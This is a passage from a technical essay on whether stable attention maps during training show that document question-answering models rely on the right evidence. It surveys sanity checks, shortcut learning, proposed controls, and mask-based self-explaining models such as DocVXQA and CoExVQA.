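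In sentences that relate a subject to an object through a verb, the pattern settled after about 5,000 steps and then only became sharper. In sentences that describe a property of something, attention to the subject increased substantially after step 30,000, in the same period as other measures of performance changed. Someone who tested only the first type would have concluded that attention had settled while the model still had a good deal to learn. It would be the same mistake to measure a document model's consistency on questions about totals and assume that it also holds for questions about payment terms.

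Attention can sharpen even when training fails. *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (2025) compares a successful and a failed training run of a small language model. In the failed run, the attention matrix gradually became sparse and low-rank, meaning that its rows were mostly combinations of a few patterns.

Attention can also shift to tokens that a map leaves out. *Fine-tuning Image Transformers using Learnable Memory* (2022) added extra memory tokens to image classifiers and found that attention to them tended to increase during training, with large differences between heads. If the same happened in a document model, the share of its attention on the page might fall from 0.50 to 0.10 while the pattern within the page stayed the same. Rescaling each map to sum to 1 would hide this drop and give a perfect epoch consistency score. Reports of the score should therefore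 include the total share of attention on the page.

The clearest measurement of attention settling during training comes from a different mechanism, channel attention, which Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) studied in image classifiers in *Stripe Observation Guided Inference Cost-free Attention Mechanism*. A channel is one of the many feature maps that a layer computes for the whole image, and channel attention multiplies each map by a number. It does not choose between regions, so it cannot highlight part of a page.

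For three images and 20 randomly chosen channels, researchers plotted the absolute change in each attention value from one epoch to the next. Most of the changes were almost zero by epoch 30, when the training schedule first cut the learning rate by 90 per cent. The values had also become nearly the same for every image. The researchers then replaced the attention module's image input with a learned set of numbers. With this replacement, ResNet50, a standard classifier, reached 76.70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.13 per cent without any attention module. The attention values were therefore stable and useful even though they did not depend on the image. The experiment does not show whether attention over regions settles in the same way.

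### Gradient-stable heads in text models

Measuring epoch consistency requires saved checkpoints, which most users of a model don't have. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, propose estimating from the finished model how easily further training would change its attention. If p is the list of attention weights that a softmax produces from scores x, the effect of small changes in the scores is given by the Jacobian matrix

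J = ∂p/∂x = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

Its diagonal entries are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the rate at which each weight changes with its own score. The trace is the sum of these entries, and since the weights add up to 1,

tr(J) = 1 − Σ pᵢ².

The trace is 0 when one token gets all the attention and 0.75 when four tokens share it equally. For the invoice maps, it is 0.58 at epoch 5 and 0.48 at epoch 10, so the sharper map at epoch 10 would change less under the same small changes in scores.

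Ostmeier and colleagues reason that the attention patterns behind what a model has learned should become stable during training. They tested this on five checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small language model, using 1,000 general-knowledge questions and their correct answers. They ranked the questions by how much the probability of the correct answer increased from each checkpoint to the next. They classed the top 10 per cent as learned and the bottom 10 per cent as unlearned, and used the middle 80 per cent as a control group.

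On the learned questions, the trace fell below that of the control group in all four steps, while on the unlearned questions it stayed close to the control group. The effect is statistically very clear (p = 1.8 × 10⁻¹²) but small, with a pooled figure of −0.0035 for the learned questions on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then used the average trace over all heads to predict whether an answer was correct, taking a lower trace as a sign that it was. Across five language models and five sets of questions, the average AUROC was 0.736, compared with 0.685 for the best other method that needs no training. The result depended heavily on the model. The AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.82 for three Qwen3 models and 0.733 for Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.536 for Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier trained on the separate values for each head reached 0.879 for Llama on one of the question sets, so its attention contained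 information about correctness that the average did not capture.

The trace estimates how far a head's attention would move for a given change in its scores. It does not measure consistency across epochs, although Ostmeier and colleagues describe heads with a low trace as stable. How far the attention moves during training also depends on the gradient that reaches the head, which they did not measure. Like entropy, the trace ignores where the attention falls, so a head fixed on an attention sink would look as stable as one fixed on the total.

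All of these models processed only text. Mann and colleagues tested vision-language models and found no visible relation between the sharpness of attention over the image and correctness, so there is little reason yet to expect the method to work with attention maps of a page.

### Document models

Papers on document models generally show attention maps from the finished model. *VisFocus* (2024), for example, presents a model that reads pages without OCR and learns in pretraining to focus on the part of the page containing a given snippet of text. In its last-layer maps, most of the attention is where the snippet is printed. This suggests that pretraining had the intended effect on attention, but the maps do not show when the pattern appeared or how steady it was.

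No published study appears to compare a document model's attention consistency across epochs with measurements of what the model relies on. We therefore don't know what consistency score to expect from a model that reads the total off the page, or whether a model that guesses the total from the table of items would score lower.

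## Whether stable attention shows grounding

The argument from stable attention to grounding has three steps:

1. The attention map shows which region of the page the model relies on.
2. A pattern that persists through training is something the model learned, not an accident.
3. What the model learned is to use the evidence for the answer.

If all three are true, the model is grounded. This argument is somewhat persuasive, because training adjusts the parameters hundreds or thousands of times, so an accidental pattern has many chances to disappear. Also, if a model usually gets the total right while its attention stays on the printed total, the simplest explanation is that it reads the total there.

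The deletion tests on documents already give reasons to doubt that an attention map shows what a model relies on. Even if a map showed this perfectly, stable attention would not establish grounding, because a pattern can persist without being learned from the task, and a model can learn a shortcut.

### Why a pattern persists

Neighbouring checkpoints usually have very similar parameters, so their attention maps would tend to agree even if the pattern had arisen by chance in the first epoch. Ten agreeing epochs are therefore not independent confirmations, and may be little better evidence than one.

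Training schedules often make attention maps more alike towards the end of training. In *Information Redundancy and Biases in Public Document Information Extraction Benchmarks*, Laatiri, Ratnamogan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LayoutLMv3, LiLT and other models with a starting learning rate of 0.00002. They halved the rate whenever ten epochs passed without a better validation score, and stopped training when the rate fell below 0.0000001, so at least ten epochs near the end ran at 1/128 of the starting rate. Maps from those epochs would probably look alike whatever the model had learned.

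Training doesn't remove every useless attention pattern. If a head has no effect on the answer, the gradient for its parameters is zero, so training leaves them unchanged, apart from any weight decay (routine shrinking of all parameters). Such a head can have one of the most stable maps in the model.

Some patterns come from pretraining. For example, Donut may already have learned to attend to printed numbers when it was pretrained to read text. Such a pattern may well be useful, but it is not evidence of what the model learned from questions about totals. Including the model from before fine-tuning as epoch 0 would show whether the pattern was already there.

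Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made this kind of comparison with photographs. They combined pictures in pairs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a classifier to name the object that came from a particular group. In their examples, the network's explanation maps highlighted both pictures before fine-tuning and only the espresso afterward, so the preference for the espresso came from the task.

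### Maps from models that have learned nothing useful

A network's architecture can produce a convincing map by itself. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests for this. The parameter randomisation test compares a trained model's map with one from a model that has the same architecture but random parameters. The data randomisation test compares it with a map from a model trained on shuffled labels, which can fit its training examples only by memorising them. If the maps look the same, they are not evidence of what the model learned about the task.

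Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3, an image classifier, in 17 stages from the output back to the input. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, did not change even when every parameter was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes in a picture without any trained model. In another method's maps, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once, but a bird was still recognisable after several stages, so someone judging by eye would have missed the change.

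*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* describes networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits with shuffled labels, until accuracy on the training pictures was above 95 per cent. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, although these networks could only guess on new pictures.

Both tests can serve as controls for stable attention. Suppose the invoice maps at epochs 5 and 10 have a rank correlation of 0.90. If the map at epoch 10 also has a correlation of 0.85 with the map from an untrained model, most of that agreement probably has little to do with training. In the shuffled-label test, LayoutLMv3 would train on invoices that each have a random word marked as the answer. If attention still settled on the total, that would not be evidence that the model had learned to answer the question.

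Adebayo and colleagues did not test attention weights. These weights come directly from learned matrices, so raw attention would probably pass the parameter test easily, and passing would be weak evidence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to HiT, a vision transformer built to be interpretable, and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But the test shows only that the maps depend on the parameters, and a map that depends on them can still miss what the answer depends on.

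Yona and Greenfeld argue that the choice of task can distort the parameter test. When a digit is the only thing in a picture, even an untrained network may highlight it. The trained and untrained networks' maps then look alike because of the task, not a flaw in the explanation method. When they trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, Guided Backpropagation's maps differed clearly from those of an untrained network, so the method passed. A total surrounded by white space on an invoice is like the lone digit, so the test would work better on pages with several amounts close together.

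In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object that the parameter test favours noisy maps. Two maps of random noise are unrelated, so a method that produces only noise gets an excellent score. They found that Guided Backpropagation did better than several gradient methods in occlusion tests but worse under randomisation.

They also show that randomising a layer may leave much of the model intact. In ResNet-34, another image classifier, the scores for 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the original scores after a layer was randomised, because residual connections carry information around the layer. In that case, a faithful map should also stay similar. Transformers have residual connections too, so an untrained control for a document model should randomise every layer. Neither group of critics disputes that a useful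 map has to depend on the model.

### The total that never moves

Suppose the total is at the lower right of every training invoice. One model learns to find the word "Total" and read the amount beside it, while another learns to read whatever amount is at the lower right. Both answer every training invoice correctly, and both have attention maps that stay focused on the same patch from epoch to epoch. If a new supplier prints the total under its address and a deposit of 300.00 at the lower right, the second model will give the deposit as the total.

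| Model | Map, usual invoice | Answer | Map, new invoice | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the total | Lower right | 1,200.00 | Under the address | 1,200.00 |
| Reads the lower right | Lower right | 1,200.00 | Lower right | 300.00 |

Covering the total on the usual invoice would not distinguish the two models, because both answers would change. Even the model that reads a fixed position uses the right evidence on that page, so its answer there counts as grounded. But the stability argument is about the model as a whole, and this model relies on the total only when the total is in its usual place.

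A model can use position without taking a shortcut. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) describes a system that checks values extracted from financial documents and measures a value's position from a nearby label instead of from the edge of the page. An amount just to the right of "Total" keeps that relative position when both move together. An attention map that is bright over the amount doesn't show whether the model used the amount's position on the page or its position relative to the label.

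Common test sets can hide the difference. SROIE is a set of 1,000 scanned receipts, and Laatiri and colleagues found that 75 per cent of its official test receipts shared a template with a training receipt. When they divided the receipts again so that no business appeared in both the training and test sets, average F1 over 14 models fell from about 94 to about 86 out of 100.

Memorised positions cannot explain the whole drop, because models that received only text lost 10.5 points on average, more than the 7.5 lost by models that also received the layout. Receipts from the same business also share its name and address, which are among the fields the models have to extract. On FUNSD, where 16 per cent of the test forms shared a template with a training form, the models with layout lost only 0.5 points.

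Some models depend more on a fixed layout than others. *Do-GOOD* (2023) tested models on forms with altered layouts and found that LayoutLM, an early document model, consistently did worse, while LayoutLMv3 and BROS did well. A result for one document model therefore may not apply to another, even if their attention is equally stable.

An attention map can also fail to reveal a shortcut. In FUNSD, all the words in a labelled block have the same box coordinates, so a model can find where the block ends from the change in coordinates. *Unveiling the Deficiencies of Pre-trained Text-and-Layout Models* (2024) reports that two models did noticeably worse on a version of the dataset with new annotations, and attributes the drop largely to this cue. A model could attend to the correct words whether it used their meaning or their coordinates.

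### How much stability is worth

Evidence favours grounding only to the extent that it is more likely under grounding than under a shortcut. If these are the only two possibilities, then

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | grounded) / P(evidence | shortcut).

The probabilities in the table are invented to illustrate this, and each row starts from even odds.

| Evidence | Probability if grounded | Probability if shortcut | Resulting chance of grounding |
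|---|---|---|---|
| Map is stable over ten epochs | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| Map is not stable | 0.05 | 0.10 | 33% |
| Answer is still right after the total moves | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% |

If an attention map has a 0.95 probability of staying stable over all ten epochs when the model is grounded, and 0.90 when it relies on a shortcut, then stability moves even odds only to about 51 to 49 in favour of grounding. Treating the epochs as independent and applying the ratio of 0.95 to 0.90 to each would give 63 per cent, which is wrong because the two probabilities already cover the whole series.

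A defender of the argument can reply that instability is more informative than stability. If the map for an invoice keeps changing after the model has learned to give the correct total, the model may have no settled way of finding it. With these figures, an unstable map lowers the chance of grounding from 50 to 33 per cent. Checking for stability could be a reasonable way to look for problems, even though passing the check is only weak evidence of grounding.

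A grounded model's attention map may also change. On an invoice that prints the total twice, attention could move from one copy to the other without any loss of grounding. A task can also shift from some attention heads to others. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) shows examples in which 20 heads account for most of the attention on the object a vision-language model has to locate. When the researchers masked those heads, attention on the object vanished and the model put its bounding box in the wrong place.

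These examples come from finished models, so they do not show whether one head takes over another's role during training. But if so few heads matter, such a change could greatly alter the map. For example, a head in layer 12 might locate the total at epoch 5, and a head in layer 15 might have taken over by epoch 10. A map of layer 12 would then stop highlighting the total, although the model still relied on it. If this were common enough to lower the probability of stability under grounding from 0.95 to 0.80, a stable map would count slightly against grounding, putting the probability of grounding at 47 per cent.

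When an attention map becomes stable may be more informative than whether it does. A map that stays the same from epoch 0 could come from pretraining or the architecture. If attention settles on the total just as accuracy rises on invoices the model has not trained on, the pattern is probably related to the improvement. But a shortcut can produce the same timing if those invoices have the usual layout.

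Ordinary test accuracy can mislead. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes models trained on written calculations in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. A baseline model reached high accuracy on ordinary test examples but failed when the calculation started further along in the text. Training with varied starting positions gave an accuracy of 97.0 per cent at position 16 and 97.7 per cent at position 64. For invoices, rising accuracy on layouts absent from the training data would therefore be better evidence of grounding than rising accuracy on familiar ones.

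A model's explanation maps can change as its accuracy falls. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained an image classifier for 200 epochs on pictures altered to mislead it. Accuracy on altered test pictures peaked at epoch 108 and later fell, although the model kept improving on its training pictures. In one example, the Grad-CAM map from the best checkpoint covered a whole car, including the wheels, while the map from the last checkpoint covered only the roof.

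The researchers chose pictures that the best checkpoint got right and the last one got wrong, so the comparison does not show how often maps change while answers stay right. It does suggest that the last attention pattern in training is not necessarily the best one. If a document model's attention settled only after accuracy on new layouts had begun to fall, its stability would be a poor reason to trust it.

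### Finding shortcuts by comparing models

Explanation maps can help researchers find shortcuts when comparing models trained on different data. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found recurring shortcuts by clustering maps. The paper's own method, OSCAR, is meant to work even when people cannot see the shortcut in the image. It compares the model under test with both a baseline trained on balanced data and a model trained to predict the suspected shortcut.

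In one experiment, the model under test predicted whether the person in a portrait had blond hair. Its training set had 4,975 women and 25 men with blond hair, and 25 women and 4,975 men with other hair colours, so gender predicted the answer almost perfectly. The third model predicted gender. For each model, OSCAR divided the maps into regions, ranked the regions by average importance, and took each region's median rank over all the test portraits.

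OSCAR then measures how far the test model (T) and the shortcut model (S) agree beyond what both have in common with the baseline (B). With r for the correlation between two rankings, this partial correlation is

r(T,S given B) = [r(T,S) − r(T,B) × r(S,B)] / √[(1 − r(T,B)²)(1 − r(S,B)²)].

If T and S correlate at 0.80 and each correlates at 0.60 with the baseline B, their partial correlation is (0.80 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.69. If T and S correlated at 0.36, the partial correlation would be 0, because their similarity to the baseline would account for all of their agreement. The calculation therefore discounts agreement on regions, such as blank margins, that all three models rank low.

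For the portraits, the partial correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97, depending on the network and how the images were divided into regions. For chest radiographs, where the patient's sex was the shortcut for predicting fluid around the lungs, it was between 0.76 and 0.92. When 40 per cent of the training examples went against the association, the correlation became negative for the portraits and moved towards zero for the radiographs.

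Achara and colleagues also repeated the portrait experiment with different random seeds, and the partial correlations hardly changed. So a sign of a shortcut can be stable across separate training runs, which is harder to achieve than stability between neighbouring epochs. But the runs started from the same pretrained parameters, and the researchers measured the stability of the correlations, not of each map.

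To test whether the regions mattered, the researchers reduced the influence of regions linked to gender and increased the influence of regions linked to hair. In one network, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 20.8 to 74.8 per cent. When they applied the adjustments to random places instead, accuracy on that measure averaged 21.1 per cent. The effect was much weaker on radiographs, where worst-group accuracy rose from 25.9 to 30.3 per cent in one network and fell slightly in another.

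OSCAR's main experiments used Grad-CAM, so they are not direct evidence about raw attention. For invoices, the baseline could be a model trained on pages with the total in many places, and the third model could predict which supplier's template a page uses. But OSCAR assumes that the same region shows roughly the same thing in every image, which is true of cropped portraits but generally not of invoices from different suppliers.

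### Controls for a claim of grounding

A useful control has to be able to give a different result if the claim of grounding is false.

| Control | What to compare | Result that would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Maps from trained and random parameters | They are as similar as maps from neighbouring epochs |
| Shuffled labels | Maps from models trained on right and random answers | Attention settles on the same region in both |
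| Several seeds | Maps from separate training runs | Attention settles in a different place in each run |
| Changed question | Maps for the total and for the sender | The same region is bright for both |
| Moved answer | Maps and answers before and after the total moves | The answer comes from the old place |
| Occlusion at every checkpoint | Maps and the effect of covering regions | Covering the bright region hardly changes the answer |

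When a model is trained with several seeds, comparing attention averaged over heads makes more sense than comparing individual heads, which may have different functions in each run. Agreement between seeds makes the attention pattern less likely to be an accident, but the experiments with OSCAR show why the model may still be relying on a shortcut.

Changing the question tests whether the map responds to it at all. Das and colleagues show that people look at different regions of the same photograph when asked different questions. But a model could pass this test by learning one fixed position for each field, such as the top for the sender and the lower right for the total.

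Moving the answer on the page directly tests whether a model relies on position. The tester moves the word "Total" and its amount together, then prints a different amount in the old place so that a model relying on position still has something to read there. Moving only the amount would leave "Total" beside the wrong figure, making the correct answer unclear.

In models that use OCR, moving the total may also change its place in the sequence of recognised words. *LayoutMask* (2023) swapped the order of some text segments from SROIE receipts, and the score for totals fell by 0.86 to 1.54 points in a version of the model that numbers words across the whole page. A tester can check whether word order or position on the page matters by making two copies of the altered invoice, one with the old word order and one with the updated order.

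Real invoices from new suppliers are a useful addition to edited ones. *DocReader* (2021) used a test set of 1,172 documents from suppliers that did not appear in the training data. *VRDU* (2022), a benchmark for extracting information from documents, also calls for tests on unseen templates, because a model that has memorised existing suppliers' templates is likely to fail on a new one. But new suppliers' invoices also differ in wording and typeface, so a wrong answer wouldn't show that position caused the error.

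For 200 invoices, ten checkpoints and 196 patches per invoice, occluding every patch at every checkpoint takes 392,000 runs of the model, compared with 2,000 to draw the maps. Covering only the total, the subtotal, the table of items and the logo would take 8,000 more. If the map changes but covering the total has the same effect throughout, different heads are probably doing the same work. If the map stays the same while the drop in probability from covering the total grows from 0.10 to 0.70, the model has come to rely much more on the total, which the map doesn't show.

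## Models that must answer from the region they highlight

An attention map doesn't show whether the answer came from the highlighted region. Some researchers avoid this problem by building models that select a region of the page in one step and compute the answer in a later step, with everything else hidden. For the invoice that prints 1,200.00 in both the total line and an "Amount due" box, a first step that selects only the total line prevents the answering step from copying the figure from the box.

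### Answering from a masked page

Souibgui and colleagues built DocVXQA by adding a small network, the mask head, to a Pix2Struct model that they had already trained on document questions. It works in three steps:

1. The model processes the whole page and the question. From the encoded patches, their positions and the decoder's attention weights, the mask head gives each patch a score between 0 and 1.
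2. The program multiplies the page image by these scores, so a patch with a score near 0 disappears. Once training is over, a threshold turns the scores into visible or hidden, and the same clean-up as for the attention masks leaves at most three boxes.
3. The same model receives the masked page with the question and writes the answer.

Attention still plays a part, but only as one input to the mask. Training minimises

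loss = answer error + β × (mask size + mask roughness) + γ × distance from the ColPali map,

with β = 5 and γ = 0.5. The answer error is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability from the masked page. Mask size is the sum of the scores, and roughness is the sum of the differences between neighbouring patches. For example, the scores 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1, 0 both have a size of 2, but the first row has a roughness of 2 and the second a roughness of 3. The penalty therefore favours connected areas, such as a line of print. The last term is the mean squared difference between the mask and a relevance map from ColPali, the separate page-search model.

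Souibgui and colleagues trained versions with some of these terms left out and tested them on DocVQA:

| Terms in the loss | Page kept | Accuracy | ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer error | 100% | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Answer error, size and roughness | 2% | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| All terms | 23% | 0.38 | 0.54 |

When trained only on the answer error, the model keeps the whole page because nothing penalizes it for doing so. The penalty on size and roughness shrinks the mask until it shows little more than the answer. Adding the ColPali term brings back some of the surrounding text and doubles the accuracy.

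That improvement makes the mask harder to interpret. If the mask leaves the word "Total" visible beside 1,200.00, that may be because DocVXQA needs the word to answer, or because training made the mask more like a ColPali map that marked it. Only a further test, such as hiding the word and asking the question again, would distinguish these explanations.

The new training also made the model worse at reading complete pages. With nothing hidden, accuracy fell from 0.56 for the original Pix2Struct to 0.51 on DocVQA, and from 0.80 to 0.57 on PFL-DocVQA. Souibgui and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from masked and complete pages at the same time. Accuracy is lower still when the model answers from the masked page, at 0.38 on DocVQA and 0.43 on PFL-DocVQA, where the mask keeps 22 per cent of the page. On PFL-DocVQA, this is a loss of nearly half the original model's accuracy.

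### What people thought of the masks

Souibgui and colleagues asked 42 people to rate masks for ten documents on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants saw the question, the correct answer and four versions of the masked page. They rated each version on context (how confident they would be of answering from the masked page alone) and clarity (whether it included only the information needed to explain the model's reasoning).

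| Mask | Context | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| DocVXQA | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| ColPali | 3.97 | 3.02 |
| Raw attention, lower threshold | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Raw attention, higher threshold | 2.26 | 2.34 |

These ratings measure how useful the masks are to readers, not how faithful they are. The clarity question is about the model's reasoning, but participants could only judge whether the visible text looked like a good reason for the answer.

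The comparison with attention is also uneven. Across the whole of DocVQA, the two attention masks kept about 8 and 4 per cent of the page, while the masks from DocVXQA and ColPali both kept 23 per cent. People will naturally be more confident of answering when they can see more of the page. The comparison with ColPali is fairer, and a second study supports its result. In that study, 12 people compared the two masks directly in 252 trials and preferred DocVXQA's in 64.7 per cent.

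### Choosing a box before reading the answer

*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExVQA, a model that separates the text that helps to find the answer from the answer itself, which a single mask doesn't do. CoExVQA first makes a heatmap of the patches relevant to the question. It strengthens or weakens each patch's features according to the heatmap, then uses the adjusted features to predict one box around the answer. It then either hides everything outside the box or cuts the box out and enlarges it. The model encodes this new image from scratch and writes the answer.

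Training pushes the heatmap towards a map from a retrieval model of the same type as ColPali, and the box towards the place where OCR software found the correct answer on the page. Indrehus and colleagues checked 200 of these places and judged about 86 per cent to be right. The finished model doesn't need OCR.

| Model | DocVQA accuracy | DocVQA ANLS | PFL-DocVQA accuracy | PFL-DocVQA ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
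| DocVXQA | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| CoExVQA, enlarged box | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| CoExVQA, rest of page hidden | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.63 |

CoExVQA with the enlarged box does better than DocVXQA on PFL-DocVQA, even though it divides the page into half as many patches (512), but it does worse on DocVQA. Its main weakness is finding the answer. When the researchers supplied the correct box and trained the model only to read it, ANLS on DocVQA reached 0.87 with enlargement, compared with 0.77 for an ordinary Pix2Struct model. The model's own boxes covered on average only 37 per cent of the marked answer on DocVQA, compared with 76 per cent on PFL-DocVQA.

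The answering step can use only the question and the contents of the box. The heatmap is a weaker restriction, because the model can still use the features of every patch when it chooses the box. Indrehus and colleagues tested the heatmap's importance by setting it to zero wherever it agreed with the retrieval model's map. Accuracy on DocVQA fell from 0.335 to 0.281, so the model kept about 84 per cent of its accuracy without the part of the heatmap meant to guide it. When they also removed the features of those patches, accuracy fell to 0.175. Removing the features of the other patches raised it slightly, to 0.357. The heatmap therefore marks patches that the model needs, but the model can often find the answer in them without the heatmap.

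Indrehus and colleagues also ran a study in which 17 people judged whether the explanations supported the model's answers. They recognised 88 per cent of the correct answers and 91 per cent of the wrong ones. When they had to answer from the explanations alone, they found the correct answer 88 per cent of the time if the model had been right and 15 per cent of the time if it had been wrong. A readable box is useful in practice because a reviewer can see the mistake if it surrounds the subtotal. However, none of the study's four parts asked people to judge answers without the explanations, so it doesn't show how much the explanations helped compared with the page alone.

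### Hiding the page without retraining

Both of these models need training. *Spatially Grounded Explanations in Vision–Language Models for Document Visual Question Answering* (Hormazábal, Cerezo-Costas and Karatzas, 2025) applies a similar restriction to an unmodified vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Its procedure, EaGERS, first prompts the model to describe how to find the answer on the page. It then divides the page into a grid, and three other models score how closely each cell matches the description. EaGERS keeps the 30 per cent of cells that do best in a vote among these three models and blacks out the rest. It then gives the model the masked page and the original question again, without the earlier description.

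| Page shown to the model | Exact answers | ANLS |
|---|---|---|
| Whole page | 71.17% | 82.90 |
| 25-cell grid | 64.20% | 75.25 |
| 50-cell grid | 66.67% | 77.94 |
| 25-cell grid with a margin | 72.72% | 82.52 |
| 50-cell grid with a margin | 74.50% | 83.31 |

The margin extends the visible areas by 15 per cent, which helps when a grid line cuts through the answer. With this margin, hiding much of the page does not reduce accuracy, and the finer grid raises the share of exact answers by 3.3 percentage points. ANLS rises by only 0.4 points, so many of the additional exact answers were probably almost right before. The procedure takes about 17.5 seconds per question instead of 7.2.

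The second answer can use only the visible cells, the question and whatever the model can guess. But the visible cells are those that three outside models matched to a description, and nothing ensures that the description reflects how the model would have answered from the full page. Hormazábal and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions sometimes point to irrelevant areas. They report no test with randomly chosen cells. Because at least 30 per cent of the page is visible, such a test would help to show how much the selection contributes.

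### Rewarding the right boxes

*Look as You Think* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) looks similar to these designs but leaves the whole page visible. It trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write its reasoning in steps, with a page number and a box for the evidence in each step, and then to give an answer and one box that supports it.

After some training on examples that people had checked, the model learns by reinforcement learning. It produces several responses to each question, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. The model is rewarded for a correct answer, the right format, a final box on the right page with an intersection over union above 0.5 with the marked evidence, and steps that match their boxes. To calculate this last reward, a retrieval model compares the text of each step with the contents of its box. The model can earn this reward only if its answer is sufficiently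 correct, and it earns less if it keeps reusing nearly the same box.

The program crops the boxes only to calculate the reward. The model can use the whole page when it answers, so the boxes are claims about the evidence and do not limit what the model uses.

The training greatly improved the boxes. On Wiki-VISA, a set of questions about Wikipedia pages, the share of final boxes that met the 0.5 standard rose from 0.8 to 53.7 per cent, and the share of correct answers rose from 69.4 to 73.6 per cent. On Paper-VISA, which uses scientific papers, the share of boxes that met the standard rose from 2.9 to 49.9 per cent, and the share of correct answers rose from 43.8 to 45.4 per cent.

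These figures also show that a model can answer correctly with a box that fails the standard. On Wiki-VISA, 73.6 per cent of answers were correct but only 53.7 per cent of boxes were, so this happened in at least 19.9 per cent of cases. Some of those boxes may still have contained the evidence, because a box that is much too large also fails. An experiment with the rewards suggests more clearly that the model did not need to place the box well to answer correctly. Without the separate rewards for correct answers and correct final boxes, the share of correct boxes on Wiki-VISA fell from 53.7 to 30.4 per cent, while the share of correct answers fell only from 73.6 to 72.7 per cent.

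Liu and colleagues do not report a sufficiency test, which would ask the question again with only the final box visible.

### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

Indrehus and colleagues write that their design encourages "faithfulness by construction", a phrase that echoes the title of *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020). They argue that the explanation faithfully reflects the model's reasoning because the decoder cannot access anything outside the selected region. The design does guarantee this limit on the decoder, and no attention map offers a similar guarantee, but the conclusion about the model's reasoning goes further than the design supports.

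The complete model does two things:

region = select(whole page, question)

answer = read(region, question)

Changing a word outside the region cannot change the answer unless it also moves the region. Suppose CoExVQA puts its box tightly around 1,200.00 and leaves out the word "Total" beside it. If covering that word makes the model box 1,000.00 instead and answer with the subtotal, then the original answer relied on a word outside the box. The box limits only what the reading step can use. The selecting step can use anything on the page, and the model may have chosen between the two amounts in that step.

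*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines a common way of training such models, which trains a selector and a reader together and penalises large selections. It proves that if one part of the input only determines which other part matters, the best solution under this training leaves the first part out. For example, an invoice might give its total in both pounds and euros, with a note at the top that the customer pays in euros. The selector can use the note to choose the euro total and then show only that figure, so the explanation omits the note that decided the answer.

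### When the mask gives away the answer

The position of the selected region can also give the reader information. Jethani and colleagues demonstrate this with L2X. They used it to train a selector to choose a single pixel from a picture of a handwritten digit, and a reader to name the digit from that pixel. The reader was right 96 per cent of the time, although one pixel cannot contain enough of the picture to identify the digit. The selector had recognised the digit from the whole picture and encoded it in the pixel's position, and the reader had learned the code.

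Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give a small example that carries over easily to a form with two tick boxes. The question is how many boxes are ticked, and the selector follows this rule:

| Boxes ticked | What the selector shows | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | First box, ticked | 2 |
| Second only | Second box, ticked | 1 |
| First only | Second box, empty | 1 |
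| Neither | Nothing | 0 |

A reader that uses the rule always answers correctly, although it never receives both boxes. Someone looking at the first case would see one ticked box offered as the explanation for the answer "2".

DocVXQA could have learned such a code, because it trains the mask and the answer together and penalises large masks, but there are good reasons to doubt that it learned an effective one. Encoding an amount such as 1,200.00 takes far more information than encoding a single digit, and drawing boxes around the regions after training would destroy any fine pattern. Accuracy also fell to 0.19 when the mask kept only 2 per cent of the page, whereas a good code would have kept it high. The risk is greater for questions with few possible answers, such as whether an invoice includes tax. CoExVQA trains the box to match the printed answer, which limits what the box can encode,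 and the reader in EaGERS has had no training that could teach it a code.

However, a mask can reveal an amount without any code. If it shows only 1,200.00, the selector has already chosen the amount, and the reader just copies it.

Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, a test for codes. It trains a separate reader on inputs with randomly hidden parts, so that the position of the visible parts carries no information about the answer. This reader answers from the selector's regions, and if it does much worse than the original reader, the original was probably using a code. For documents, one could train a second Pix2Struct model on pages with random regions hidden, which would also make masked pages familiar to it, and give it DocVXQA's masks. But the test would not show why the selector chose the total over the subtotal, because the second model would also copy the only visible number.

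Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that ruling out leaks entirely requires the probability of selecting a region to depend only on what is inside that region. If two invoices look the same within a region, the selector must be equally likely to choose that region on both, whatever the rest of the page contains. A selector that processes the whole page first, as in DocVXQA, CoExVQA and EaGERS, does not guarantee this.

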